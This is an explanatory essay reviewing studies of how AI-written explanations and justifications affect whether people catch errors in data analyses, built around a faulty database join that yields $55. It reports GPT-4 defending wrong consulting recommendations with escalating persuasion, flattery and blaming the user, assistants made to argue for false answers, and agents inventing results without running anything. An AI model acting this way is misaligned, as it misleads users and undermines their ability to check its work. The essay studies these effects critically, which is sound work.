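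Expressed certainty changed people's confidence a lot in Steyvers's experiment but had no effect on trust in Park's, perhaps because the experiments differed in several ways. Steyvers's participants mostly didn't know the answers, and the text stated outright how sure the model was. Park's participants were judging moral questions on which they had their own opinions, and the confident words were scattered through the reasoning. They had also just answered a question about errors, which may have put them on guard before they rated their trust. Each of them saw only one tone, while Steyvers's participants could compare "sure" with "not sure" over 40 questions. A reader of a data analysis has no answer of their own, like Steyvers's participants, but seldom sees two tones side by side, which is closer to Park's experiment.

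The verdict also affected how people judged the reasoning. When the AI's verdict matched the label in the dataset of moral situations, 4% of people reported an error in reasoning that was sound, compared with 27% when it didn't match. Some participants apparently took a conclusion they disliked as proof that the argument was faulty. Readers who judge the reasoning by the result will look hardest at analyses with surprising results, and less hard at one with an unsurprising result like the $55.

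The researchers gave the same explanations to six AI models, which also had the most trouble with omissions, catching 30–68% of them compared with 70–94% of contradictions. In a follow-up test, one general prompt to find errors caught 31% of omissions, while a prompt that listed the types of flaw caught 79%, both with a 20% false-alarm rate. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions caught 90% but also flagged about half of the sound explanations.

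### Narratives for predictions from tables

Two papers from May 2026 tested prose that accompanies predictions from tabular data, a task closer to data analysis than answering exam questions or making moral judgments. The raters were people in one paper and AI models in the other.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 320 people each made 20 decisions with the help of GPT-4o's predictions. Some saw a table of facts about a student, such as study time and absences, with a prediction of whether the student would pass. Others saw census data about a person with a prediction of income. One group saw no explanation of the predictions, while the other three read explanations that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. All three kinds of explanation were similar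 in length and reading level.

People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03), but more persuasive explanations didn't increase this further, as the researchers had expected they would. The extreme version seems to have been less effective than the neutral one, and its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect of subtler polish, but it does count against the idea that more persuasive prose always makes people more likely to follow the AI.

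Accuracy didn't differ clearly between the groups (p = 0.44). Marusich and colleagues also found no evidence that explanations affected confidence calibration, or how closely people's confidence tracked whether their decisions were right. At least as much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions as on right ones. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, but it fits the quiz-question results described earlier.

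Two features of this experiment might have changed the size of the effects. The explanations appeared word by word, and participants couldn't answer until the text was complete, so they probably read more of it than a busy employee would. They also saw the correct answer after every decision, so they could have learned that explanations weren't a sign of accuracy.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality Without Usefulness* that narratives that explain predictions work as cues for trust and don't help with decisions. In their study, a standard forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote narratives describing which inputs had pushed each prediction up or down. The same two models then stood in for human readers on five tasks, such as estimating how far off a prediction was. The narratives didn't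 clearly improve accuracy on any of them.

One of these tasks included a version of the photocopier experiment. Some judges received the right narrative for a prediction, some received the narrative for a different week, and some received none.

| Narrative | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

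The experiment doesn't firmly support the paper's claim that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. The correct narrative clearly raised confidence (p = 0.002), while the result for the mismatched narrative, which was for another week, was borderline (p = 0.051). The difference between the two narratives was not significant (p = 0.12), but that doesn't show that their effects were equal. The mismatched narrative also had some relevant content, since it described the same household and forecasting program.

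A different task is a closer parallel to the $55. The researchers altered the data so that past electricity use was too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, then had the program make new predictions. The narratives described these predictions faithfully, including which inputs mattered, but presented the altered data as if nothing were wrong. The judges decided whether each prediction was reliable. The d′ and c values are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

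| Judges saw | Called reliable when the data were sound | Called reliable when the data were altered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 95.0% | 70.0% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Narrative | 98.3% | 85.0% | 1.08 | −1.58 |

Lukassen and colleagues emphasize that the narratives halved the rate at which judges caught unreliable predictions, from 30% to 15%. But the judges' ability to tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones hardly changed. They became more willing to call everything reliable, which did a lot of harm when the data were unsound and little otherwise. A faithful description of a faulty calculation seems to have reassured these models, just as it would reassure people if explanations mainly persuade.

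It remains open whether people would react the same way. Lukassen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers by Shymanski, Brue and Sen in which human users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. As with irrelevant neuroscience, though, people may find an explanation satisfying without accepting it.

### Which of these features a data summary has

The best causal evidence that style persuades people is for length and for stated certainty about an answer. Confident wording within the reasoning affected how many errors people reported, but not how much they trusted the system. The evidence that people read an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agree with it is mainly correlational. Park and colleagues' participants who trusted the system more reported fewer errors (r = −0.45), but noticing an error would also lower someone's trust.

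The last column of the table is a rough judgment based on the products and examples described earlier, because none of these experiments counted how often real summaries have each feature.

| Feature | Effect found in people | In a data-analysis summary |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | More confidence, no better discrimination | Uncommon for single queries, common for reports by agents |
| Stated certainty about the answer | More confidence | Usually implied, because the text gives the number without a hedge |
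| Confident words in the reasoning | Fewer reported errors, similar trust | Occasional |
| Openly persuasive style | No clear gain over neutral text | Rare |
| Ease of reading | Slightly more likely to seem true, when colour made text easier to read | Nearly always |
| Irrelevant technical detail | Poor explanations more satisfying to non-experts | Possible wherever the text names tables and operations |

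A typical summary of a single query is short and neutral, so its most consistent features are smooth prose and an unhedged number. Smooth prose had only a small effect in the original experiments, whose participants weren't reading AI analyses. The unhedged number is more worrying, because a sentence like "The average November order was $55" gives the reader no reason to doubt the figure, even though it doesn't explicitly claim certainty.

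A standard warning that results may be wrong wouldn't solve this, because it would appear beside both the $70 and the $55. A specific doubt, such as the open choices that the models tested by Xu and colleagues sometimes named, is more useful because it gives readers something to ask about. A reader who learns only that the system is "somewhat sure" can do little except trust the figure a bit less.

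## Whether the effect appears when people judge queries and data analyses

Few studies have asked people to judge answers from a database or a data analysis, and no published experiment seems to have shown people the same analysis with different narrations. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, came closest by giving three groups different amounts of explanation for the same database answers. Tian, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, compared whole tools, which differed in much more than their explanations. In 2023, Gu and colleagues observed professionals checking AI analyses, but gave everyone the same kinds of material. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, compared using an AI assistant with writing SQL by hand and did not vary explanations.

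The models are old by current standards. Rai and colleagues used T5-base, a small language model they trained to write SQL, and Tian and colleagues used SmBoP, a specialised text-to-SQL model. Gu and colleagues used OpenAI's Code Interpreter, and Ipeirotis and Zheng used GPT-4o as it was in spring 2025. In the first two studies, software built the explanations clause by clause from the query. These explanations were stiffer than a chatbot's prose, but they should describe the query accurately, so people probably didn't accept wrong answers because of false descriptions.

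### Thirty database answers

The 97 participants in the experiment by Rai and colleagues were undergraduates with no programming background, so their skills match the shop owner's well. Each judged the same 30 answers, 17 right and 13 wrong. They saw the question, the result, the database layout and a few sample records, but never the SQL.

One question asked for the name of the airport with the code AKO. All three groups saw a confidence score, which averages the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its query. The second group also saw which words in the question had influenced the model most, such as "airport" and "AKO". The third group also read the query as a series of steps: take all records from the airports table, keep those with the code AKO, and return the airport's name. These steps had their own confidence scores, highlighted words and views of the data.

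The table gives the paper's acceptance rates and average viewing times. The d′ and c values are calculated from those rates, as before.

| Explanation | People | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 30 | 68.8% | 50.5% | 0.48 | −0.25 | 17 |
| Score and highlighted words | 32 | 68.6% | 51.5% | 0.45 | −0.26 | 18 |
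| Score, highlighted words and steps | 35 | 72.8% | 54.7% | 0.49 | −0.36 | 36 |

Compared with the confidence score alone, the full explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about four points and did not change d′. We would expect this pattern if explanations persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Total accuracy was between 59.9% and 60.9% in all three groups.

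However, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance test. If all judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones. Averaged over all 30 answers, acceptance rose by 4.1 points, with a margin of 4.2. The true margins are probably wider, because some people accept more answers than others whatever they read. Detecting a four-point rise on wrong answers would take roughly 190 people per group, and more if their judgments are correlated. The rise is similar to the one Kim and colleagues found for wrong quiz answers without sources, but an experiment this small would usually fail to detect an effect of that size.

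The results are more informative about benefits. By the same rough calculation, the full explanation is unlikely to have improved d′ by much more than 0.25, whereas the error-exposing explanation in the earlier example improved it by 0.84. With the full explanation, people spent twice as long on each answer but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If an explanation helps by making answers easier to check, this one seems to have failed.

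Rai and colleagues suggest two reasons. The detail may have been persuasive, or there may have been too much of it for people who didn't know SQL. One participant complained about "the very long steps to read through". In the groups that saw more than a confidence score, people judged answers correctly more often when they spent longer on them, so the explanations may have helped those who worked through them. But people chose how long to spend, and careful people may do better with any explanation.

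A third possibility is that most of the steps, like the accurate description of the shop's faulty query, gave no sign of the error. The paper doesn't break down the 13 wrong answers by type of mistake, so readers can't check this.

It's also unclear how much of the rise, if it is real, came from prose. The full explanation repeated a confidence score at several steps, and most of the model's scores were above 95%, even for wrong answers. One participant remarked on a system that was "99.99% certain, but was actually incorrect". An explanation can also seem convincing without any prose. Another participant, who saw highlighted words but no description of the query, found the AI "often wrong but still convincing".

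Rai and colleagues favour the middle level of explanation, because only the group that received it became more accurate over the session. I find this unconvincing. That group's total accuracy was no higher than the others', so if its members improved, they must have started out worse. The improvement is also inferred from a line fitted to 30 scattered averages. And all the participants, unlike the shop owner, learned after each judgment whether it had been correct.

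For that owner, the low accuracy in all three groups is more worrying than the differences between them. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 57%, only three or four points below the participants' scores. The participants knew that the system made mistakes and had practised on ten examples, yet they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. People who didn't know SQL were poor at catching errors even without the steps, when they saw only a confidence score.

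### Professionals with the code in front of them

Gu and colleagues gave 22 data professionals much more information. Each participant saw the AI's prose explanation, its code with comments, the original data, and tables showing the data at intermediate stages. In the scenario, an intern had given the AI a request and wanted to know whether its answer was right. In 39 of the 52 reviews, the analysis contained an error.

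Four people reviewed one of these, the miscount of November returns described earlier. Two noticed a possible problem. A third, a program manager who worked with spreadsheets every day, accepted the answer after what looked like a careful check. This reviewer went through the original orders, used the explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and found that the result matched.

The check couldn't have failed, because the expected answer came from the same procedure as the actual answer. A careful shop owner who repeated the described steps in a spreadsheet would also get $55.

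A software engineer with 15 years' experience made a similar mistake on a task about flights. The AI had applied its filters in the wrong order and counted booking rows instead of distinct flights, an error like the shop's repeated orders. The engineer doubted the result at first, but after comparing the explanation and code with the data, decided that it "looked more or less correct".

The engineer's four colleagues on the same task, though, all noticed a possible problem. Two of them saw from the explanation that the steps were in the wrong order, and one of those two went on to suspect that the AI hadn't grouped the rows by flight. A third thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and investigated. All five people had the same explanation, so whether it reassured or alerted someone depended partly on the reader.

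Explanations helped reviewers find errors in other tasks too. In a task about Bollywood films, one reviewer saw from the AI's explanation of its result that it had included *Jurassic World*. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI said it assumed that a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. Two reviewers questioned its reading of the columns and noticed the mistake. Gu and colleagues observed that people often found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions clearly, although it didn't always do so.

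One reviewer was reassured because the steps were "exactly what I would have done but in SQL". This probably wasn't overreliance, because the reviewer noticed an error in a flawed analysis by reading its code comments and had no objection to a second analysis, which was correct. Agreeing with a description can be a good reason to accept an answer if the reader knows how to do the analysis. Another reviewer, who had never used Python, worked out the steps in SQL and compared them with the AI's explanation and comments.

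The paper's appendix lists what people did in each review. By a rough count, reviewers noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 flawed analyses and in 6 of the 13 sound ones. These aren't rejection rates, because people sometimes dismissed a suspicion, or reached a verdict without the researchers recording an earlier suspicion. But the counts suggest that the professionals could somewhat distinguish flawed analyses from sound ones, and that suspicion was common even when nothing was wrong. One program manager who couldn't follow the code well enough to trust the intermediate tables never reached a verdict on a correct analysis.

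The study can't show whether the explanations did more good than harm, because every participant had them. Participants were probably also more careful than usual, because they had just completed a practice task with a deliberate error and their only job was to look for mistakes. The researchers had mostly chosen analyses that Code Interpreter got wrong, so the proportion of errors in the study doesn't measure how often it fails.

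Still, the cases suggest which errors an explanation can expose. *Jurassic World* contradicted what the reviewer knew about films, and the order of the filters contradicted the request. The mistake about returns was harder to see because "items" in the request could mean either units or products, and the AI had picked one meaning without saying so.

In 41 of the 52 reviews, people started by following the AI's procedure, usually with some help from the data. In 17 of the 31 cases where they had noticed a problem but not yet settled it, they then shifted their focus to the data or kept it there. If readers mostly examine the data after the procedure has made them suspicious, a fluent explanation of a wrong analysis may keep them from doing so.

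### Explanations that readers can click on

Tian and colleagues built SQLucid, a tool that connects each step of its explanation to the data. Pointing at a column's name highlights that column in the database. Clicking a step shows the table as it stands after that step, and the user can correct the query by rewriting the step in plain English.

Thirty people from a university, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid and two older tools, MISP and DIY. With MISP, users answer multiple-choice questions about uncertain parts of the query. With DIY, they use menus to correct how the tool matched their words to the database. All three tools ran on the same text-to-SQL model, and participants had ten minutes for eight tasks with each tool. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's averages.

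| Tool | Tasks finished, of 8 | Finished tasks that were correct | Wrong answers handed in per person | Confidence, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 1.4 | 3.79 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 1.9 | 5.29 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 1.0 | 6.42 |

People finished more tasks with SQLucid, got more of them right, and were more confident. Those who had never used SQL solved an average of 5.4 tasks correctly, almost as many as the five experts, who averaged 5.9. This is good evidence that people without programming training can use a plain-language explanation of a query.

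The table isn't good evidence about the effect of the prose because its percentages measure finished tasks, and finishing a task correctly required people to repair the query as well as notice the error. The model's first query was wrong about half the time with every tool. SQLucid let people rewrite a faulty step, but people who spotted the same mistake in MISP might have had no way to fix it. DIY also explains queries in steps, so its users had an explanation too.

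SQLucid's advantage over MISP looks smaller when measured by the number of wrong answers people handed in. That number fell from about 1.4 to 1.0 per person, although people also finished more than twice as many tasks with SQLucid. Much of the gap between 56% and 85% therefore comes from SQLucid's users producing more right answers. Compared with DIY, SQLucid reduced wrong answers more, by about half.

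In a second study, Tian and colleagues had eight people use SQLucid with some of its features switched off. When people had only the text of the explanation, which they could still edit, 81.6% of the tasks they finished were correct. When they also had the highlighting and intermediate results, 84.3% were correct, a difference of roughly one task in a group this small. But they finished 6.4 tasks on average instead of 4.9, and were more confident.

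Most of SQLucid's accuracy may therefore come from its editable text. But every version people used included an explanation, so it's unclear from the study how much reading the steps helped and how much being able to change them did. The extra features seem to have helped people work faster and feel more confident, but there is little sign that they helped people catch more errors.

An example from the paper shows what a step-by-step account does well. A user asks about the first quarter of 2022, and one of the steps reads "Keep the records where month is January." Anyone can see that this is wrong, because it contradicts the request. The shop's error would look different. SQLucid would describe the faulty query in steps like these:

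1. Merge the data in the orders and payments tables.
2. Keep the records from November.
3. Return the average order value.

None of these steps contradicts the question "What was the average value of our November orders?" The error is in the first step, a join, and people find joins the hardest to understand from a description. Tian and colleagues had three people try an earlier system that offered little more than text, and the participants struggled to understand how tables fit together. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that some participants in the original study of DIY also had trouble following explanations of joins.

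The intermediate results could help here. If the shop owner clicked on the first step, they would see order B three times, which would look strange even to somebody who doesn't understand joins. The repetition would be much easier to miss in a long table.

Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a less favourable result for interactive explanations, from an experiment by Ning and colleagues. It compared editing AI-written SQL directly with using three repair tools, one of which gave step-by-step explanations. The tools made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. Participants nevertheless preferred the step-by-step explanations, and people without expertise found them more useful. Preferences were also a poor guide to performance when Lim and colleagues tested reasoning formats.

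### Analysts who could read the query

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the problem is that most readers can't check the SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited 20 people who could, all of whom had worked or trained with databases. Each answered 12 questions. Ten used a commercial assistant that wrote the SQL, and the other ten wrote it by hand in Snowflake. The assistant always displayed its query, and users could edit it before running it.

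Users of the assistant answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 39 points to a gain of 2. The assistant timed out on 11 of the 12 questions for one participant. Without that person, the figures are 50% and 64% (p = 0.14). These numbers come from a version of the paper in which the authors recalculated everything from the raw data.

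The assistant cut the time per question by about 31%. As a result, both groups produced roughly the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the assistant and 4.2 without. But the assistant's users also gave more wrong answers in the same time, which might be acceptable if somebody else checks the work afterwards.

This experiment compares two ways of working, so it can't separate the effect of any text the assistant produced from the effect of its other features. The assistant's main output was a query and a table of results. The questions gave detailed hints about which columns and operations to use, such as that "most orders" meant the maximum of a count. Vaguer questions might have favoured either group.

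The study does show how often wrong answers look normal to people who know SQL. Of the 65 wrong submissions from users of the assistant, 34 came from queries that ran without trouble and returned a believable result, as did 26 of the 43 wrong submissions from people who wrote their own SQL. Each group made 120 submissions, so these errors accounted for 28% and 22% of the totals, and people overlooked plausible errors nearly as often in their own queries. A larger part of the accuracy gap came from questions that got no answer, mostly because of the timeouts.

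One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people who had the assistant submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, which also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. These users could read the query, and the faulty condition was on the screen. A narration such as "I counted authors whose names contain Adam" would have been accurate, and they might have accepted it just as easily.

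Ipeirotis and Zheng also compared the correctness of people's final answers with what they had said aloud while working. Only 11 participants had usable recordings, and four of them had used the assistant.

| During the task, the participant | Correct with the assistant | Correct with hand-written SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed satisfaction | 57% | 65% |
| Expressed no satisfaction | 38% | 67% |
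| Expressed confusion | 31% | 57% |
| Expressed no confusion | 67% | 88% |

Satisfaction did not reliably indicate a correct answer, either with the assistant (p = 0.43) or without it (p = 1.0). Participants expressed satisfaction with intermediate steps as well as final results, which may have weakened the connection. Confused participants, however, were wrong more often in both groups. This is only a correlation, since hard questions probably cause both confusion and mistakes. But confusion gives readers a reason to ask for help, which they lose if a narration removes the confusion without correcting the query.

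## Whether asking the system to justify itself corrects or persuades the reader

A reader who doubts an analysis will often ask the system that produced it to check or defend its work. The system usually replies with more narration, which may reveal an error but may also persuade the reader to drop a justified doubt.

### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment that researchers ran with the consulting firm BCG. In one part, 373 consultants advised a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in for revenue growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the answer that the spreadsheet alone seemed to give. The researchers designed the case this way so that GPT-4, then among the most capable models, would get it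 wrong on the first attempt.

One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after training in prompting it. Graders who didn't know which brand was the right choice then scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 for how clear, coherent and persuasive it was.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
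| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average coherence score | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 were right less often, by 19 percentage points on average, but graders rated their recommendations as better written, even the wrong ones. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3, and GPT-4 added roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, which puts wrong recommendations written with it at about 7. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged just under 6. The estimate for wrong recommendations has a margin of error of about 1.5 points because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong. The graders were also scoring the writing, and nobody asked them whether they would follow the advice. But a manager who sees only the recommendation is in much the same position, and would have had no reason to prefer the correct ones.

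*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training showed consultants an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of task. The trained consultants did no better than the untrained ones and may have done worse, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Candelon and colleagues suggest that training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool.

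Many participants told the researchers in informal conversations that they found GPT-4's rationale very convincing. This fits the view that explanations persuade, but the experiment can't confirm it. Nobody saw GPT-4's recommendation without its reasons, so the recommendation alone may have misled people. The researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure how much harm GPT-4 does in ordinary consulting work.

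### What GPT-4 replied when consultants pushed back

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, later analysed the conversations in which consultants had questioned GPT-4's answers to this case. Ferrazzi and Smith's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* lists three ways a consultant could try to validate an answer: fact-checking, exposing flaws and pushing back.

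Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, refers to 244 consultants in the study, while Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, refers to 72. The 72 are those who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The 244 are almost certainly all the consultants who had GPT-4 for this case, because the two groups in the table add up to 244. If so, about seven in ten consultants never made an attempt that the researchers counted, although their bonuses depended partly on their performance.

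Walsh also reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts, and mentions this figure alongside the 72 consultants. If those 72 had typed them all, each would have written about 60, or one every half minute for someone who took the average time. Spread over all 244 consultants, the total comes to about 18 each, which is more plausible. The 4,339 prompts are therefore probably everything the 244 consultants typed, with far fewer of them being attempts at validation.

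The researchers found that GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. It first added statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. After further questions, it used a wider mix of arguments. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that replies could flood users with data and analyses they hadn't requested.

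The researchers sorted these tactics into the three classical modes of persuasion:

- Appeals to credibility included showing calculations and admitting errors while treating them as minor. One reply blamed the user: "it seems you did not provide any financial data".
- Appeals to logic included comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original recommendation.
- Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant, copying their language and referring to the two of them as "we".

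The categories describe how a reply argues, but they don't distinguish manipulation from an honest defence. A good accountant, or a system that had correctly answered $70, would also show the calculation and cite figures when questioned.

Counting the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies does not show that they caused anyone to accept its recommendation. To test that, an experimenter would have to give some doubtful consultants a persuasive reply and others a plain one, then compare their decisions. In this study, each consultant saw whatever GPT-4 generated, and the most persistent consultants, who saw the most tactics, may have differed from the others in many ways. Randazzo also raises the possibility that some consultants gave in because they ran out of patience.

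Walsh doesn't report how often GPT-4 changed its recommendation when challenged, which would be the most useful figure. The summaries give the impression that it rarely did. But even a low rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4 abandoned correct answers when challenged in the same way, and it tended to get this case wrong.

In a blog post, Downes (2026) objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023 and doubts that the case has a single correct answer. The objection about the answer is weaker, since 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the one that the researchers counted as correct. The model's age is a serious problem because developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since then. A newer model might admit mistakes more readily, or might abandon a right answer as soon as somebody questions it. The study is good evidence that a model can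 respond to doubt with more persuasion, but we can't reliably infer from it how often current systems do this.

### Assistants that were wrong every time

More recent experiments measured whether people changed their answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5 and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In each student's first four conversations, it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one, which gave it a good or bad record. The fifth conversation tested the effect of that record.

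The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked a question that the student had answered correctly with high confidence, 95% on average, and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Some students had no conversation, only a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer without a reason. The table shows how many ended up choosing the wrong answer.

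| Form of advice | Feedback on earlier questions | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong in every conversation still talked 48% of students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 21% with feedback. Each group had between 39 and 61 students, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 16 points, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

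Conversations were more persuasive than hints, at 42% compared with 17% across all conditions. Both gave the same wrong answer, so the difference must come from what the conversations added, which included reasons, replies to objections and more time with the assistant. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Still, more discussion of a false answer made people more likely to adopt it, which is a warning for readers who ask for a justification.

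The first two experiments used questions on which students had little confidence, which is closer to the shop owner's position. In the second, students received no feedback, and the assistant argued against their original answer whether or not it was right. Between 88% and 90% of students adopted the assistant's answer, regardless of its record. The assistant had a large effect, even though students this unsure would often have switched anyway. The researchers put the rate expected by chance at around 40% in the first experiment.

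Students could sometimes tell true claims from false ones when they knew something about the question. The first conversation in those two experiments was about a question they had answered confidently. The assistant persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. On the low-confidence questions at the end, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Its arguments apparently did little to help students spot a false claim unless they already had some idea of the answer.

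Without feedback, students also had some sense of which assistants were unreliable. In the second experiment, they said that an assistant with a perfect record had been wrong less often (3.0 on a seven-point scale) than one with the worst possible record (4.0). But they were just as likely to adopt the worse assistant's final answer. A shop owner might likewise say that AI analyses are often wrong and still use the $55 figure.

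The rates in the table shouldn't be read as predictions for ordinary data tools, which, unlike these assistants, haven't been instructed to argue for a false number. The participants were also psychology students, and most conversations lasted little more than a minute. In the second experiment, students who exchanged more messages were slightly less likely to adopt the assistant's answer (p = 0.049). Those students may have been more sceptical to begin with, but the result doesn't support the idea that longer questioning wears people down.

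### When no feedback comes

The experiments always gave correct feedback within seconds. In data analysis, people often get no feedback when a number is wrong. If the owner uses the $55 to set a minimum order for free delivery and profits then fall, the cause could be the threshold, the season or a competitor, and nothing would show that the query was wrong.

The feedback readers do get may mislead them, because the faulty query passes any test on a month without instalments. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant's good record put students at a disadvantage when it finally argued for a wrong answer. Two thirds of those who had seen it proved right four times accepted the wrong answer.

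An owner could get better feedback by asking the system questions an accountant has already answered. These questions have to include difficult cases, such as months with instalments, because otherwise the system can pass every test and still be wrong on the next request.

### Two questions about the $55

The owner could also respond to the $55 by asking, "Are you sure?" The system might then find the faulty join and correct it. Or it might reply, "Yes. I ran the query again and got $55, which lies between your smallest and largest orders." Both claims could be true, but the faulty query returns $55 every time it runs.

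When a reader asks the system whether its analysis is right, a confident "yes" is informative only if the system is less likely to give it when the analysis is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 analyses are wrong, and when asked, the system withdraws 6 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 right ones. It stands by the other 85, of which 4 are wrong, so the error rate among the analyses it stands by is just under 5%, down from 10%. But if it withdraws only 1 of the 10 wrong analyses and the same 9 right ones, it stands by 90, of which 9 are wrong, and the error rate is still 10%. The reader can't tell from the "yes" which kind of system gave it.

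A reader could instead ask, "How many rows did each order contribute to the average?" The system can answer by keeping the join from its original query and counting the rows.

```sql
SELECT o.order_id, COUNT(*) AS rows_in_average
FROM orders AS o
JOIN payments AS p ON p.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.order_date BETWEEN '2025-11-01' AND '2025-11-30'
GROUP BY o.order_id;
```

| order_id | rows_in_average |
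|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 3 |

The owner can see the problem without understanding joins, because an average order value should count each order once and this query counts order B three times. The correct query would have given 1 for both orders. In a shop with 40,000 orders, the owner could ask for the largest number of rows that any one order contributed, which should also be 1.

The same question helps with the average payment, where the system had chosen between $35 and $56.67 without mentioning it. Order B again contributes three rows to the $35 figure, so the owner can see that customers who pay in instalments have more influence on the result. The count doesn't show whether that is a mistake, but it lets the owner notice the choice and ask about it.

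The system can still answer the better question badly. If it counts rows in the orders table instead of the joined data, it will report one row per order and wrongly reassure the owner. It might also make up a plausible count without running anything, as some agents have done with other work. The owner should ask for the result as a table from the database, along with the total number of rows in the average. If the counts per order don't add up to that total, the counts and the average come from different data.

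Some errors wouldn't show up in the row counts. If the owner wanted delivery charges included and the order_value column leaves them out, the average would be wrong even though each order contributed one row. To catch that error, the owner could ask "What did you use as the value of order A?" and compare the answer with the receipt.

Walsh's article recommends two other defences: checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the output. Comparing order A with its receipt is an example of an outside check. A separate AI critic could also work, but plausible explanations make AI judges more lenient too, so the critic should probably see the request, the query and the data without the narration.

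The biggest obstacle is knowing what to ask. People can ask "Are you sure?" whatever their doubt, but they are most likely to think of the question about rows if they already suspect that orders are repeated. An owner who has never heard of a join could start with "Show me the rows you averaged", which doesn't require a guess about what went wrong.
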